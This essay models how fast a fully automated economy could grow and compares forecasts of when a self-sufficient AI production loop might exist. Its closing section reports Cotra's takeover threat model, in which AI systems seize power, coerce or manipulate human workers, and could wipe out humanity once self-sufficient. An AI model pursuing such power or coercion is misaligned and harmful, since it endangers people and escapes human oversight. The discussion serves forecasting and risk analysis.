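If machines could do all the work, a closed loop using today's production methods could probably double in size every one to two years. Reaching that pace would take several years, because the present economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. All the estimates below assume that machines do everything, including the repairs and supervision that people still provide. They do not cover when a loop might close.

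### An economy with one product

Suppose an economy makes a single product, a machine that makes more machines. Each year it uses up some of its output in production, sets some aside to replace worn-out machines, and adds the rest to its stock. Three numbers then determine how fast it can grow:

- a is the share of output that production uses up.
- k is the capital (here, the stock of machines) needed for each unit of yearly output.
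- d is the share of the capital that wears out each year.

The growth rate is:

g = (1 − a)/k − d

With the illustrative values a = 0.5, k = 0.7 and d = 0.08, a stock of 700 machines makes 1,000 a year. Production uses up 500 and another 56 replace worn-out machines, which leaves 444 to add to the stock. The growth rate g is therefore 444/700, or 0.63 a year, and output doubles in 0.69/0.63, or 1.1 years. Halving the number of machines needed for a given output (k) would raise g to 1.35, while halving the rate at which they wear out (d) would raise it only to 0.67.

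Real economies grow far more slowly because they reinvest much less. People consume about four fifths of what the American economy produces, according to AI Frontiers, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless today because nobody would be free to work in them, but a fully automated economy could also build machines to work in them.

### Adding the suppliers

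A machine factory depends on steelworks and power plants, which also need machines. Suppose it takes 50 cents of materials to make $1 of machines. A factory making $1 of machines a year contains 50 cents of machinery, and a plant making $1 of materials a year contains $2. To make $1 of machines a year, this economy therefore needs 50 cents of machinery in the factory and $1 in the materials plant. If nothing wears out, it grows at 1/1.5, or about 0.67 a year.

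It can keep that up only if two thirds of its machinery is in materials plants. With any other split, one industry holds the other back until new investment corrects the balance. An economy's von Neumann growth rate is the fastest it can grow when it reinvests all net output in the right proportions. The rate is named after John von Neumann, who also worked out the logic of self-copying machines.

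For hundreds of industries, the calculation uses matrices, which are tables of numbers:

(I − A − D)x = gKx

- x lists the yearly output of every industry.
- I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged, so Ix is total output.
- A gives the inputs that each industry uses up. One entry might be the dollars of steel in a dollar of cars.
- D gives the buildings and equipment that each industry has to replace each year, per dollar of its output.
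- K gives the buildings and equipment of each kind that an industry needs for every dollar of yearly output.
- g is the growth rate, which is the same for every industry.

The left side is the output that remains after industries have used their inputs and replaced worn-out capital. The right side is the new capital they need to grow at the rate g. Several combinations of g and x may solve the equation, but only one has a positive output for every industry, and its g is the von Neumann rate. With a single industry, D is d × k and the equation reduces to the simple formula.

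### Binder's estimate for the United States

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series of posts, Damon Binder fills in these matrices with American data. He takes A, which covers 398 sectors, from the US government's detailed input-output tables for 2017. He gets K and D from official figures on buildings, equipment and wear, and adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants that private industry relies on.

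In the revised version, from May 2026, robots and AI replace every worker. A robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works around the clock. If each hour of its work would otherwise cost $30, the robot pays for itself in six weeks. The AI runs in data centres on eight-GPU servers. Each server costs $425,000, including its share of the building and cooling, and replaces about 130 workers. The figure of 130 comes from Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of the computing power needed to match a human brain. The highest plausible value for that computing power is 10,000 times the lowest.

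Binder calculates growth for different working hours. "Emergency" hours are the hours plant managers say their plants could run in a war, with all shifts staffed but normal stops for maintenance. "Nonstop" means all 168 hours of the week. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Current hours: growth per year (doubling time) | Emergency hours | Nonstop |
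|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 1.38 (0.5 years) |
| Cost of robots and AI | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 1.26 (0.6 years) |
| Doubled mining and fuel costs | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) | 1.20 (0.6 years) |
| Construction delays | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (0.7 years) |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

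Before consumption, the economy doubles in 1.2 years at emergency hours and in about 9 months running nonstop. Binder expects an automated economy to fall in between. It would probably be closer to the emergency figure, since machines that need regular cleaning and new parts can't run every hour of the week, whoever services them. Machines that run longer hours may also wear out faster, which would take about 2.5 percentage points off the growth rate at emergency hours and 9 points off the nonstop rate.

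In this calculation, machinery would rise from 1.1% of output today to 17%, and construction from under 5% to nearly 20%. Robots would account for only 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%.

Binder writes in AI Frontiers that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly, but his own figures don't quite support that. If robots cost ten times as much and replacing each worker takes ten times the computing, growth at emergency hours drops from 0.79 to 0.46 per year. This is a large drop, although growth is still very fast, with a doubling time of 1.5 years.

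The result doesn't depend much on using American data. Binder repeated the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries, using less detailed tables. Outside Britain and Ireland, where the data look unreliable, the rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France.

### Poorer ore and less oil

A growing loop would use up the richest ore first. When ore contains half as much metal, a mine has to dig and crush twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. The average copper content of mined ore has already fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5%. Binder estimates that an economy twice today's size would have to mine ore with 0.37% copper, and that an economy ten times today's size would have to mine ore with 0.15%. With 0.15% ore, mines would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne of copper as they do today. Below roughly 0.1%, most copper is held inside the crystals of ordinary rock,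 and extracting it would take hundreds of times more energy.

Even so, poorer ore barely slows growth in the model, because metal mining is a small part of the economy. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77. Aluminium could also replace copper in most wiring, and in motors if they were about 1.3 times larger. Iron is plentiful enough that a tenfold increase in mining would raise equipment needs by at most 40%.

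Dysprosium, a rare earth element that helps magnets work at high temperatures, would be harder to supply because it occurs mixed with other rare earths that the loop would need much less of. Miners might have to process 50 to 100 times as much material as the dysprosium they wanted. Motors without dysprosium exist, but they are weaker for their size.

Oil is a much bigger problem than metal. Growing the capital stock fourfold would use up most of the remaining oil. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much equipment, growth at emergency hours would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. Coal would last far longer, but burning that much would be disastrous for the climate.

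Electrifying everything avoids the fuel problem but takes more capital. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage at projected 2030 costs, the growth rate is 0.45, and with nuclear power it is 0.50. These figures leave out construction delays. If delays reduced the solar rate by the same proportion as in the table, the economy would take about 1.8 years to double. If energy payback were the only limit, solar capacity could double in about eight months, but the loop also has to build everything that uses the power.

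Binder says he doubled mining and fuel costs to cover the switch to renewable power, but his electrification figures suggest a bigger slowdown. For a solar-powered loop, nearly two years is a better estimate than 1.2. Batteries for long cloudy spells would slow growth further.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* includes the objection that producing 30 times as much would take more of the resources we now use than the world has. On Binder's numbers, that is true of oil and probably of copper at today's costs, but not of iron or aluminium. A loop that grew 30-fold would therefore have to change its methods along the way, and some of those changes would take research as well as construction.

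### The first few years

Today's economy couldn't immediately grow at the von Neumann rate because it has too many shops, offices and houses and too few machine-tool factories. Binder modelled the transition using a simplified table of 71 industries and a planner who chooses where to invest. AI Frontiers reports that in this model, electricity output would double in about four years and again in another two.

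Electricity output would grow slowly because the industry is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Machinery output could double within months because it starts from a small base. The number of robots would grow from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Binder considers this broadly in line with Denain and Rivière's study, which he says gives a plausible range of 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030.

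A simpler version of the model treats the automated economy as a separate sector that starts with nothing. The rest of the economy invests a fraction f of its output in it every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. If c is the capital needed per unit of yearly output, the time until the sector is as large as the existing economy is:

t = ln(1 + g × c/f)/g

With g at 0.59 and c at 3, investing 13% of output, about what the United States now puts into buildings and equipment, gives a wait of 4.5 years. Investing only 0.1% gives 12.7 years. A 130-fold cut in investment makes the wait less than three times as long because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment. An industrial explosion is therefore hard to stop through reluctance to invest alone.

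A real transition would be messier than either model. Binder expects factories and investors to bid against each other for machinery and construction workers, which would make physical goods more expensive at first. Companies might also hire more factory workers during the boom. The planner in his model never builds the wrong factory, but real investors would sometimes misjudge which part was about to run short.

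### Could the loop use better methods?

Today's production methods suit an economy where labour is expensive. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder works out what would happen if companies chose methods for an economy where labour is cheap and capital is scarce. He considers only methods that exist now or that American industry used in the past.

The safest change is to remove things that exist only for human workers, such as offices, payroll systems and drivers' cabs. Combined with faster construction, this raises growth at emergency hours to 0.88 a year. Other savings would come from running every plant more like the best ones, building cheaper equipment that doesn't last as long, and using more robots in place of expensive specialised machines. Together, these changes raise the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41 a year.

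If the economy doubles every year, it makes sense to build less durable equipment. A machine that lasts 30 years would spend most of its life as a tiny part of a vastly larger industry, and the materials needed to make it last that long would be more useful in a second machine now.

Binder finds that the American economy's von Neumann rate has more than halved since 1947. Companies replaced workers with machines, so they now need more capital for the same output. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment would suit a robot economy better than a modern mill with five workers and far more machinery. Letting each industry choose from past and present methods, along with some of the other changes, brings the rate to between 1.69 and 1.84.

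Binder's central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling in four to eight months. The top of that range is doubtful. Few people still know how to build and run a 1947 factory, and official statistics don't record the skills that made those methods work. The comparison is also less reliable for products that have changed a lot since then.

Construction delays also matter more at these speeds. If new capital takes L years to start producing, and capital yields a net output of r per year, then:

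g = r × e^(−gL)

With a half-year delay, growth is 0.70 when r is 1. Doubling r to 2 raises growth only to 1.13. Beyond some point, building machines faster helps more than making them more efficient. Binder assumes that AI eliminates permitting time and cuts construction to the fastest times anyone has achieved, but a new fab would still need months of adjustment before it made good chips.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

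Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar's *The industrial explosion* (May 2025) reached a similar doubling time by a rougher method. It divides the process into three stages: AI first directs human workers, then robots replace the workers, and eventually very small machines replace the robots.

*The industrial explosion* estimates that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold. In this estimate, AI coaching would make workers about twice as productive, better management would make firms three times as productive, and people leaving office jobs would double the number of manual workers. These factors multiply to 12, which the paper rounds to about 10. Its online summary says this could happen "within a few years".

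This estimate looks much too high. The best firms are partly the best because they employ the best workers, so multiplying the first two factors counts some of the gain twice. Doubling the number of workers wouldn't double output unless the number of machines doubled too. Binder's figures for management are also far lower. He reports that an American plant at the 90th percentile makes about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and that AI could close about a third of that gap. That would raise the average plant's output by about 15%. Davidson and Hadshar may be comparing output per worker, which varies more between firms because some have better machines.

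For the second stage, they use two methods to estimate how soon robots could double in number. Both ratios are upside down in their summary table, though the worked examples use them correctly. The right versions are:

- doubling time = value of a factory's capital / value it adds in a year
- doubling time = cost of a robot / value of its work in a year

The first method uses American manufacturing in 2022. The note gives $2.6 billion of value added and $5.4 billion of capital, but these must be trillions. American GDP was around $26 trillion that year, according to official accounts, and manufacturing provided about a tenth of it. Binder's total for all private plant and equipment, from the same statistical agency, is about $27 trillion, so $5.4 trillion is a believable share for manufacturing. The ratio of capital to annual value added is 2.1 years either way.

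Davidson and Hadshar then shorten this to a year or less, because AI could run factories day and night and manage them better. But a ratio for manufacturing alone leaves out the mines and power plants that have to grow with it. The main advantage of Binder's method is that it includes them. In the example of machines and materials, the factory adds 50 cents of value with 50 cents of machinery, which suggests a growth rate of 1 a year. Including the materials plant lowers the rate to 0.67.

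In the second method, a $100,000 robot does work worth $240,000 a year, so it pays for itself in five months. The paper lengthens this to between one and two years because the robots would also need new factories, then halves it because AI would replace the engineers and managers. The end of the appendix gives the likely doubling time as "on the order of a few years", longer than the one year in the main text. The estimate is best read as a range of one to a few years.

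They also expect growth to speed up as robots become cheaper to make. In other industries, costs have typically halved after one to five doublings of production, and if robots cost half as much, their number could double in half the time. If the first doubling takes a year and the doubling time halves after every three doublings, the first three doublings take 3 years, the next three 1.5 years, and the next three 0.75 years. The total never exceeds 6 years, however many doublings follow. With a constant one-year doubling time, 30 doublings would take 30 years.

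Physical limits would cap how fast the machines could multiply, and Davidson and Hadshar use living things as a guide to that cap. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so machines might eventually manage days or weeks. This is evidence that fast copying is physically possible, but animals don't have to make steel beams or chips, as the machines would. Davidson and Hadshar's most aggressive extrapolation of cost trends gives a doubling time of under a second, which suggests that these trends are no guide at this scale.

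### Would chips hold it back?

Binder's calculation could miss a shortage of advanced chips. The input-output tables record transactions in dollars and group all chips into one industry, so the model assumes that the supply of the most advanced chips can grow as easily as the supply of simple ones. Binder thinks chips are unlikely to be the bottleneck, but he hasn't studied them in detail.

The shortage would depend mostly on how much computing a robot needs. On Carlsmith's central estimate, one modern GPU could run almost four robots, so 100 million robots would need about 27 million GPUs. At 60 GPUs per wafer, that is about 450,000 wafers. An EUV machine exposing 220 wafers an hour for 8,000 hours a year could handle about 117,000 wafers if each needed 15 exposures. Four machines could therefore print the chips in a year, and ASML sold 48 in 2025.

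At the top of Carlsmith's range, robots would need 100 times as much computing. Making the chips would take nearly 400 of ASML's machines a year, which is about eight years of sales at the 2025 rate. These numbers also leave out defective chips, memory, and the AI systems doing office work and research. So nobody knows yet whether chips would be closer to a trivial constraint or a severe one.

Long construction times wouldn't by themselves rule out fast growth. If a fab takes three years to build and adjust, the economy grows 5.9-fold in that time at Binder's rate of 0.59, so work on each fab has to start when the economy is about a sixth of the size it will be when the fab is ready. This is feasible if chips are a small part of the economy's output. But planning ahead wouldn't speed up growth in the first few years, when the only extra advanced chips would come from fabs that companies had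 already started building.

The number of AI chips made each year is already doubling roughly every year, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. That matches the pace a loop would need. Some of this growth has probably come from giving AI a larger share of existing fab capacity, which can't go on forever. A loop that ran short of EUV machines could make more 7-nanometre chips, though this would take more wafers and electricity.

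### If people still have to do one job in twenty

Full automation is a demanding assumption, but Binder argues in AI Frontiers that a few remaining human tasks would slow the loop only later. If people must still do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to that task, and production can grow 20-fold before it runs out of workers. In general, if people must do a share s of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/s.

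A 20-fold rise takes 4.3 doublings, or about five years at Binder's rate for emergency hours. He expects AI to have learned the remaining tasks by then.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. If the last 5% is lifting boxes, millions of people could switch to it quickly. If it is polishing EUV mirrors or finding out why a fab's yield has dropped, growth depends on how fast people can learn those skills, and someone from an unrelated job, such as accounting, would need years of training to be much help. AI coaching could shorten the training. Some people would also stay in other jobs, such as nursing and teaching. If half the workforce did, the limit would be tenfold.

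The workers would also need to be in the right places. If every mine still had one task that required a human, a mining industry 20 times larger would need people willing to live near 20 times as many mines. A nearly closed loop could therefore grow a great deal, but the limit may be well below 20-fold if the remaining tasks require skill or are spread across many sites.

### Consumption and regulation

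People will want to use some of what the machines make. The last row of Binder's table allows for this with a standard economic model, in which people weigh consuming now against consuming more later. As a rough guide, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the amount of goods going to people.

Half is a high share, since the world now invests about a quarter of its output and even China invests only around 40%. Binder replies that returns would be far higher than they are today, and that countries and companies would fear falling behind. If two equal countries can each grow at 0.8 a year by reinvesting everything, and one does so while the other reinvests half, the first will be 2.2 times as large as the second after two years. This argument is plausible for rivals in an arms race, but less convincing for a country whose voters would rather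 have houses, or for companies that can't see who would buy another factory's output.

Regulation could slow the loop by delaying construction. Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, a summary of an interview with Binder, reports that roughly annual doubling holds even under heavy regulation, but his results on delays are a little less favourable. If new buildings took an average of two years to become productive, growth at emergency hours would fall to about 0.48 per year, a doubling time of 1.4 years, before any allowance for poorer ore and costlier fuel.

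A ban would do more than a delay, but Binder thinks bans would fail because an automated economy could grow almost anywhere, and any country that allowed one would soon be much richer than its neighbours. This is a good argument for robot factories, which many countries could build, but a weaker one for advanced chips, because only one company makes EUV machines and a few governments can control where they go.

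### Why economists forecast so much less

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most. Binder points to a widely cited analysis by the Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu, which put AI's contribution to American GDP at about 1% over ten years. He objects that Acemoglu essentially assumed AI would stay as capable as it was in 2023.

Some of the gap exists because Binder counts physical output, such as steel, electricity and machines, while GDP values goods at their prices. If machines made goods extremely cheap, a 20-fold rise in the number of goods might raise GDP by much less than 20-fold. Services that people want from other people, such as childcare, would become a larger share of spending.

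History also supports the economists. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay points out that rich countries already struggle to keep growing at about 3% a year, which makes much higher rates hard to believe. Binder answers that rich countries need new ideas to grow because they can't manufacture workers, whereas an economy that could manufacture them would grow simply by making more of everything. Past growth rates may therefore be a poor guide to a fully automated economy, but they are still a good guide as long as people do some of the essential work and can't easily be replaced.

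The two sides therefore disagree more about whether there will be an automated economy than about how one would behave. Binder accepts that economists could be right on the first question. Vasco Grilo, who reposted the interview by Moorhouse (2026), thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

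## When might the loop close, and why do forecasts differ?

Most forecasts about robots and AI concern something easier than a closed loop. In 2026 Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee each forecast when the loop itself would close, and their dates are decades apart.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, AI systems could probably keep growing and evolving for centuries. In their debate, Lee puts the chance of a self-sufficient AI population within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

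### Automating AI research first

Cotra expects AI to automate AI research before it automates mines and factories. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation*, a 2026 post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, she defines three thresholds for any sector:

- Adequacy: without people, the machines would still produce something, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than losing all the people.
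- Supremacy: the sector would produce more if the people left. Chess is already like this, because a chess program gains nothing from a human partner.

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, since tractors and harvesters would stand idle without people. AI research may be close. Cotra expects it to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI systems could learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mines and fabs, from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the whole AI production chain, from power plants to chips, would then mostly require using AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

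*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives Cotra's median dates as early 2030 for parity in AI research and mid-2032 for parity in AI production. The post's author expects research parity in early 2031 and gives a median of late 2034 for production parity, but defines production parity to also include everything needed to win wars.

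Parity in production implies adequacy, because if production stopped completely without people, losing the AI systems couldn't be worse than losing the people. Cotra's median for something like a closed loop is therefore probably 2032 or earlier. Adequacy alone wouldn't quite meet her definition of self-sufficiency, since an industry that made 1,000 chips a year without people would still shrink if 2,000 wore out. Supremacy in production would go well beyond self-sufficiency. She thinks that by then every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they wanted to.

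Lee bases his forecast on how slowly earlier robots spread. Besides the delivery robots, he cites Waymo, whose software handled about 99% of cases correctly ten years ago. Reaching 99.99% meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and nobody could predict how long that would take. But human engineers did that work, so Waymo's progress is weaker evidence about a world where AI does most of the research. Whether AI research reaches parity around 2030 will be an early test of Cotra's forecast.

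### Bodies, brains and repairs

Cotra thinks software limits robots more than their bodies do, and that the same was true of driverless cars. Lee doubts that today's robot hands are good enough, whatever software controls them. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works* finds that companies already use robots commercially to deliver food, carry goods around warehouses and inspect remote sites, but not for most factory and household tasks. The existing uses depend mostly on navigation, which needs good software but not hands, so either view could explain why they came first.

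Lee also worries about repairs. He imagines a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week of work. If the motor cost $500, replacing it every week would cost $26,000 a year, nearly as much as the $30,000 Damon Binder assumes for a whole robot body. Many employers would find a person cheaper.

An AI population trying to survive without people wouldn't have that choice. It would need robots that could make the motors and fit them fast enough. If fitting one took four hours of robot labour, the job would take only about 2% of the robots' time. Poor reliability might therefore do more to delay the spread of robots than to stop them from sustaining themselves. Lee accepts that an AI could get by with robots that broke down weekly if it needed only a thousand of them, but he thinks it would need far more.

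He expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from the first robot with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable ones. Denain and Rivière's estimates allow a rough check. Suppose demand surges at the end of 2027 and companies make 5 million humanoids in 2031, towards the low end of their plausible range for that year. If output then doubled every year, the total built would pass 100 million in 2035, eight years after the surge. With 30% annual growth, it would take until 2038.

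So Lee's lower figure seems reasonable for 100 million robots, and 20 years looks long unless demand is weak. The calculation doesn't account for robots wearing out or helping build more robots. It also assumes that robots become good enough to cause the surge by the end of 2027, which is the part Lee doubts most.

### Why companies might stop at 99%

Lee argues that for most tasks, a simple robot bolted to the floor can already do 90% of the work more cheaply than a humanoid, with a person bringing it parts and fixing it when it breaks. He expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone for the rest, and then scale up. If he is right, robots could transform industry without bringing the loop much closer to closing.

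Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over the remaining work, and she compares this to software. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess with specialised methods, but language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time from very broad training. Physical work may follow the same pattern, though robots have much less data to learn from.

Lee's argument is convincing while labour is plentiful, because a company with one worker for every hundred robots saves little by replacing that worker. The argument weakens as the industry grows. If the number of robots rose 20-fold, the company would need 20 times as many people for the work that isn't automated, and so would all its competitors. Wages for that work would rise until automating it was cheaper than hiring people.

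Lee and Cotra have a similar disagreement about fabs. Clara Collier, the moderator, suggests that running fabs without people would be hugely profitable. Lee asks whether people are the bottleneck, since a fab might not run much faster without them. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more fabs, because TSMC isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects the bottleneck is expertise that is hard to write down.

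TSMC's experience in Arizona, where about half the early staff came from Taiwan, supports Lee's suspicion. But it also supports Cotra's point about incentives, because if the supply of experts limits expansion, an AI that could do their work would be worth far more than their salaries. Whether AI can learn that work is still an open question. Cotra expects that it can, and her ten-year forecast assumes large gains in general intelligence as well as automation of the physical work.

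### A route that skips robots

Cotra doesn't think the loop has to consist of robots. AI systems far more intelligent than people might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to copy themselves. Bacteria already copy themselves, which shows that such machines are physically possible.

Lee uses biology to argue for a longer timeline. Aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody knows how to build a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. Similarly, no steel or plastic hand can heal a cut as a human finger does. Matching the body might require a different kind of technology, which could take decades to develop even with AI's help.

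In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill put atomically precise manufacturing last, after self-replicating robots. Cotra thinks it could come first. She doesn't estimate the probability of this route, saying only that it is hard to justify a very low one. This makes her overall forecast hard to test, because slow progress in robotics would lower only the part that depends on robots.

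### What could change their minds by 2029

Lee and Cotra would both watch humanoid robots over the next two or three years. Lee cares especially about cost and ease of repair. If companies quickly began making huge numbers of humanoids, even ones with poor hands, he would take it as a sign that he was wrong, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. Cotra would like to know whether $100 million could buy a great robotic hand, and if not, why not. If general-purpose robotics stagnated, she would forecast a later date for the robot route.

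If robots spread quickly but few were humanoid, Lee would conclude that people still had an essential role, while Cotra would count any kind of automation as progress if it took over more of the production chain.

Most humanoids still go to entertainment and research, so shipment figures don't help much in choosing between forecasts. Repair records would be more useful. Companies that operate humanoids know how often the robots fail and what each repair costs, so they could resolve part of the disagreement by publishing the data.

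Tacit knowledge is harder to test, because experts are nearly always around to help. A chipmaker could run a small test by shutting down one production line, barring its experts, and seeing whether an AI with the manuals and some robots could restart it. The argument about the last few per cent will probably take longest to settle, because it depends on what companies do once almost everything else is automated.

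### Forecasts of easier things

Metaculus, a forecasting website, hosts a series of robotics questions that Epoch AI launched in April 2026. The forecasters have become more optimistic. In June, they estimated that commercially available robots would be able to build a personal computer by August 2030, and by October their estimate had moved up to February 2030. On another question, 112 forecasters gave a 74% chance in July that a general-purpose robot able to learn tasks from video would sell for under $20,000 before 2030, up from 45% the previous October.

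These tasks are much easier than closing the loop, because a robot that builds a computer starts with finished chips and a robot that builds a house starts with materials somebody else has made. Yet the forecasters don't expect robots to build a small house alone until August 2032, about when Cotra expects AI to reach parity across the whole AI production chain. Only 16 people had answered the question about the house, so this is only weak evidence that her timeline is unusual.

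A much more pessimistic forecast comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, on a large scale. They multiply the probabilities of ten steps, each assuming that the earlier ones succeed:

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.16 × 0.60 × 0.46 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.004

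The first three steps are inventing the algorithms, getting AI to learn faster than people, and running it for under $25 an hour. The next two are building cheap, capable robots (60%) and massively expanding chip and power production (46%). The last five are avoiding derailment by regulation, AI-caused delays, wars, pandemics and depressions.

The 16% for running costs lowers the result most. It relies on an estimate that a human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least 100,000 times Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, which Binder uses. If the first three steps were certain, the remaining seven would still give a probability of only about 10%. That is close to Lee's figure for a similar period, though Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reach it partly by allowing for wars and pandemics that could push the date past 2043.

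In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, so the 69-year gap probably comes mostly from the wording. The survey predates three years of rapid progress, and researchers might give earlier dates now.

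| Who | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 32 forecasters | Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture alone | November 2029 |
| Metaculus, 23 forecasters | Robots on sale can build a personal computer alone | February 2030 |
| Metaculus, 21 forecasters | Someone launches a $500 billion project to expand robot manufacturing | 60% before 2031 |
| Cotra | AI systems matter more than people to AI production | Median mid-2032 |
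| Metaculus, 16 forecasters | General-purpose robots can build a small house alone | August 2032 |
| Redwood Research | As for Cotra's mid-2032 forecast, plus fighting wars | Median late 2034 |
| Cotra | AI could keep copying itself if everyone died | More likely than not by early 2036 |
| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less | 0.4% by 2043 |
| Lee | AI could keep copying itself if everyone died | Under 10% within 20 years, median 50 years |
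| Survey of AI researchers | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 50% by 2116 |

### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra argues that AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they wiped out humanity. The argument assumes that they want to survive and judge their own needs correctly. An AI that wrongly believed it could manage without people might still kill them.

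Cotra thinks AI systems that took power before they were self-sufficient could get the remaining physical work done by manipulating or coercing people. If they needed ten million people, they would have to control something like the workforce of a medium-sized country, and large-scale refusal could stop them. But a small group of captives or willing helpers might be enough if they needed only a thousand.

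The workers' skills would matter too, because a thousand people who made EUV mirrors could halt chip production by refusing to work, while an AI could easily replace a thousand who carried boxes. Lee hopes people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece.

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, without giving a calculation. An input-output table could provide a better estimate:

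workers = ℓ(I − A)⁻¹y

Here I and A are the same matrices as in Binder's growth calculation, and y is yearly spending on AI in each industry, including new buildings and equipment. The term (I − A)⁻¹ adds the output of suppliers, their suppliers and so on, and ℓ is workers per dollar of output in each industry.

A simpler calculation gives a rough estimate of how many people the chain employs. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI, all of that money ends up as wages, profits or taxes somewhere along the chain. At $50,000 per worker, the chain employs 20 million people, and at $200,000 it employs 5 million. Cotra's guess is therefore plausible but could be several times too high, because chip companies earn very large profits with few employees.

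Neither method gives the minimum number of people AI systems would need. Many of the people in the chain work on expanding it, so a loop that only had to maintain itself would need fewer. But the calculation leaves out the people who grow the workers' food and treat their illnesses. To find the minimum, researchers would have to record what people still do in fabs, mines and power plants. Cotra wants someone to do this and to repeat it as the number falls.
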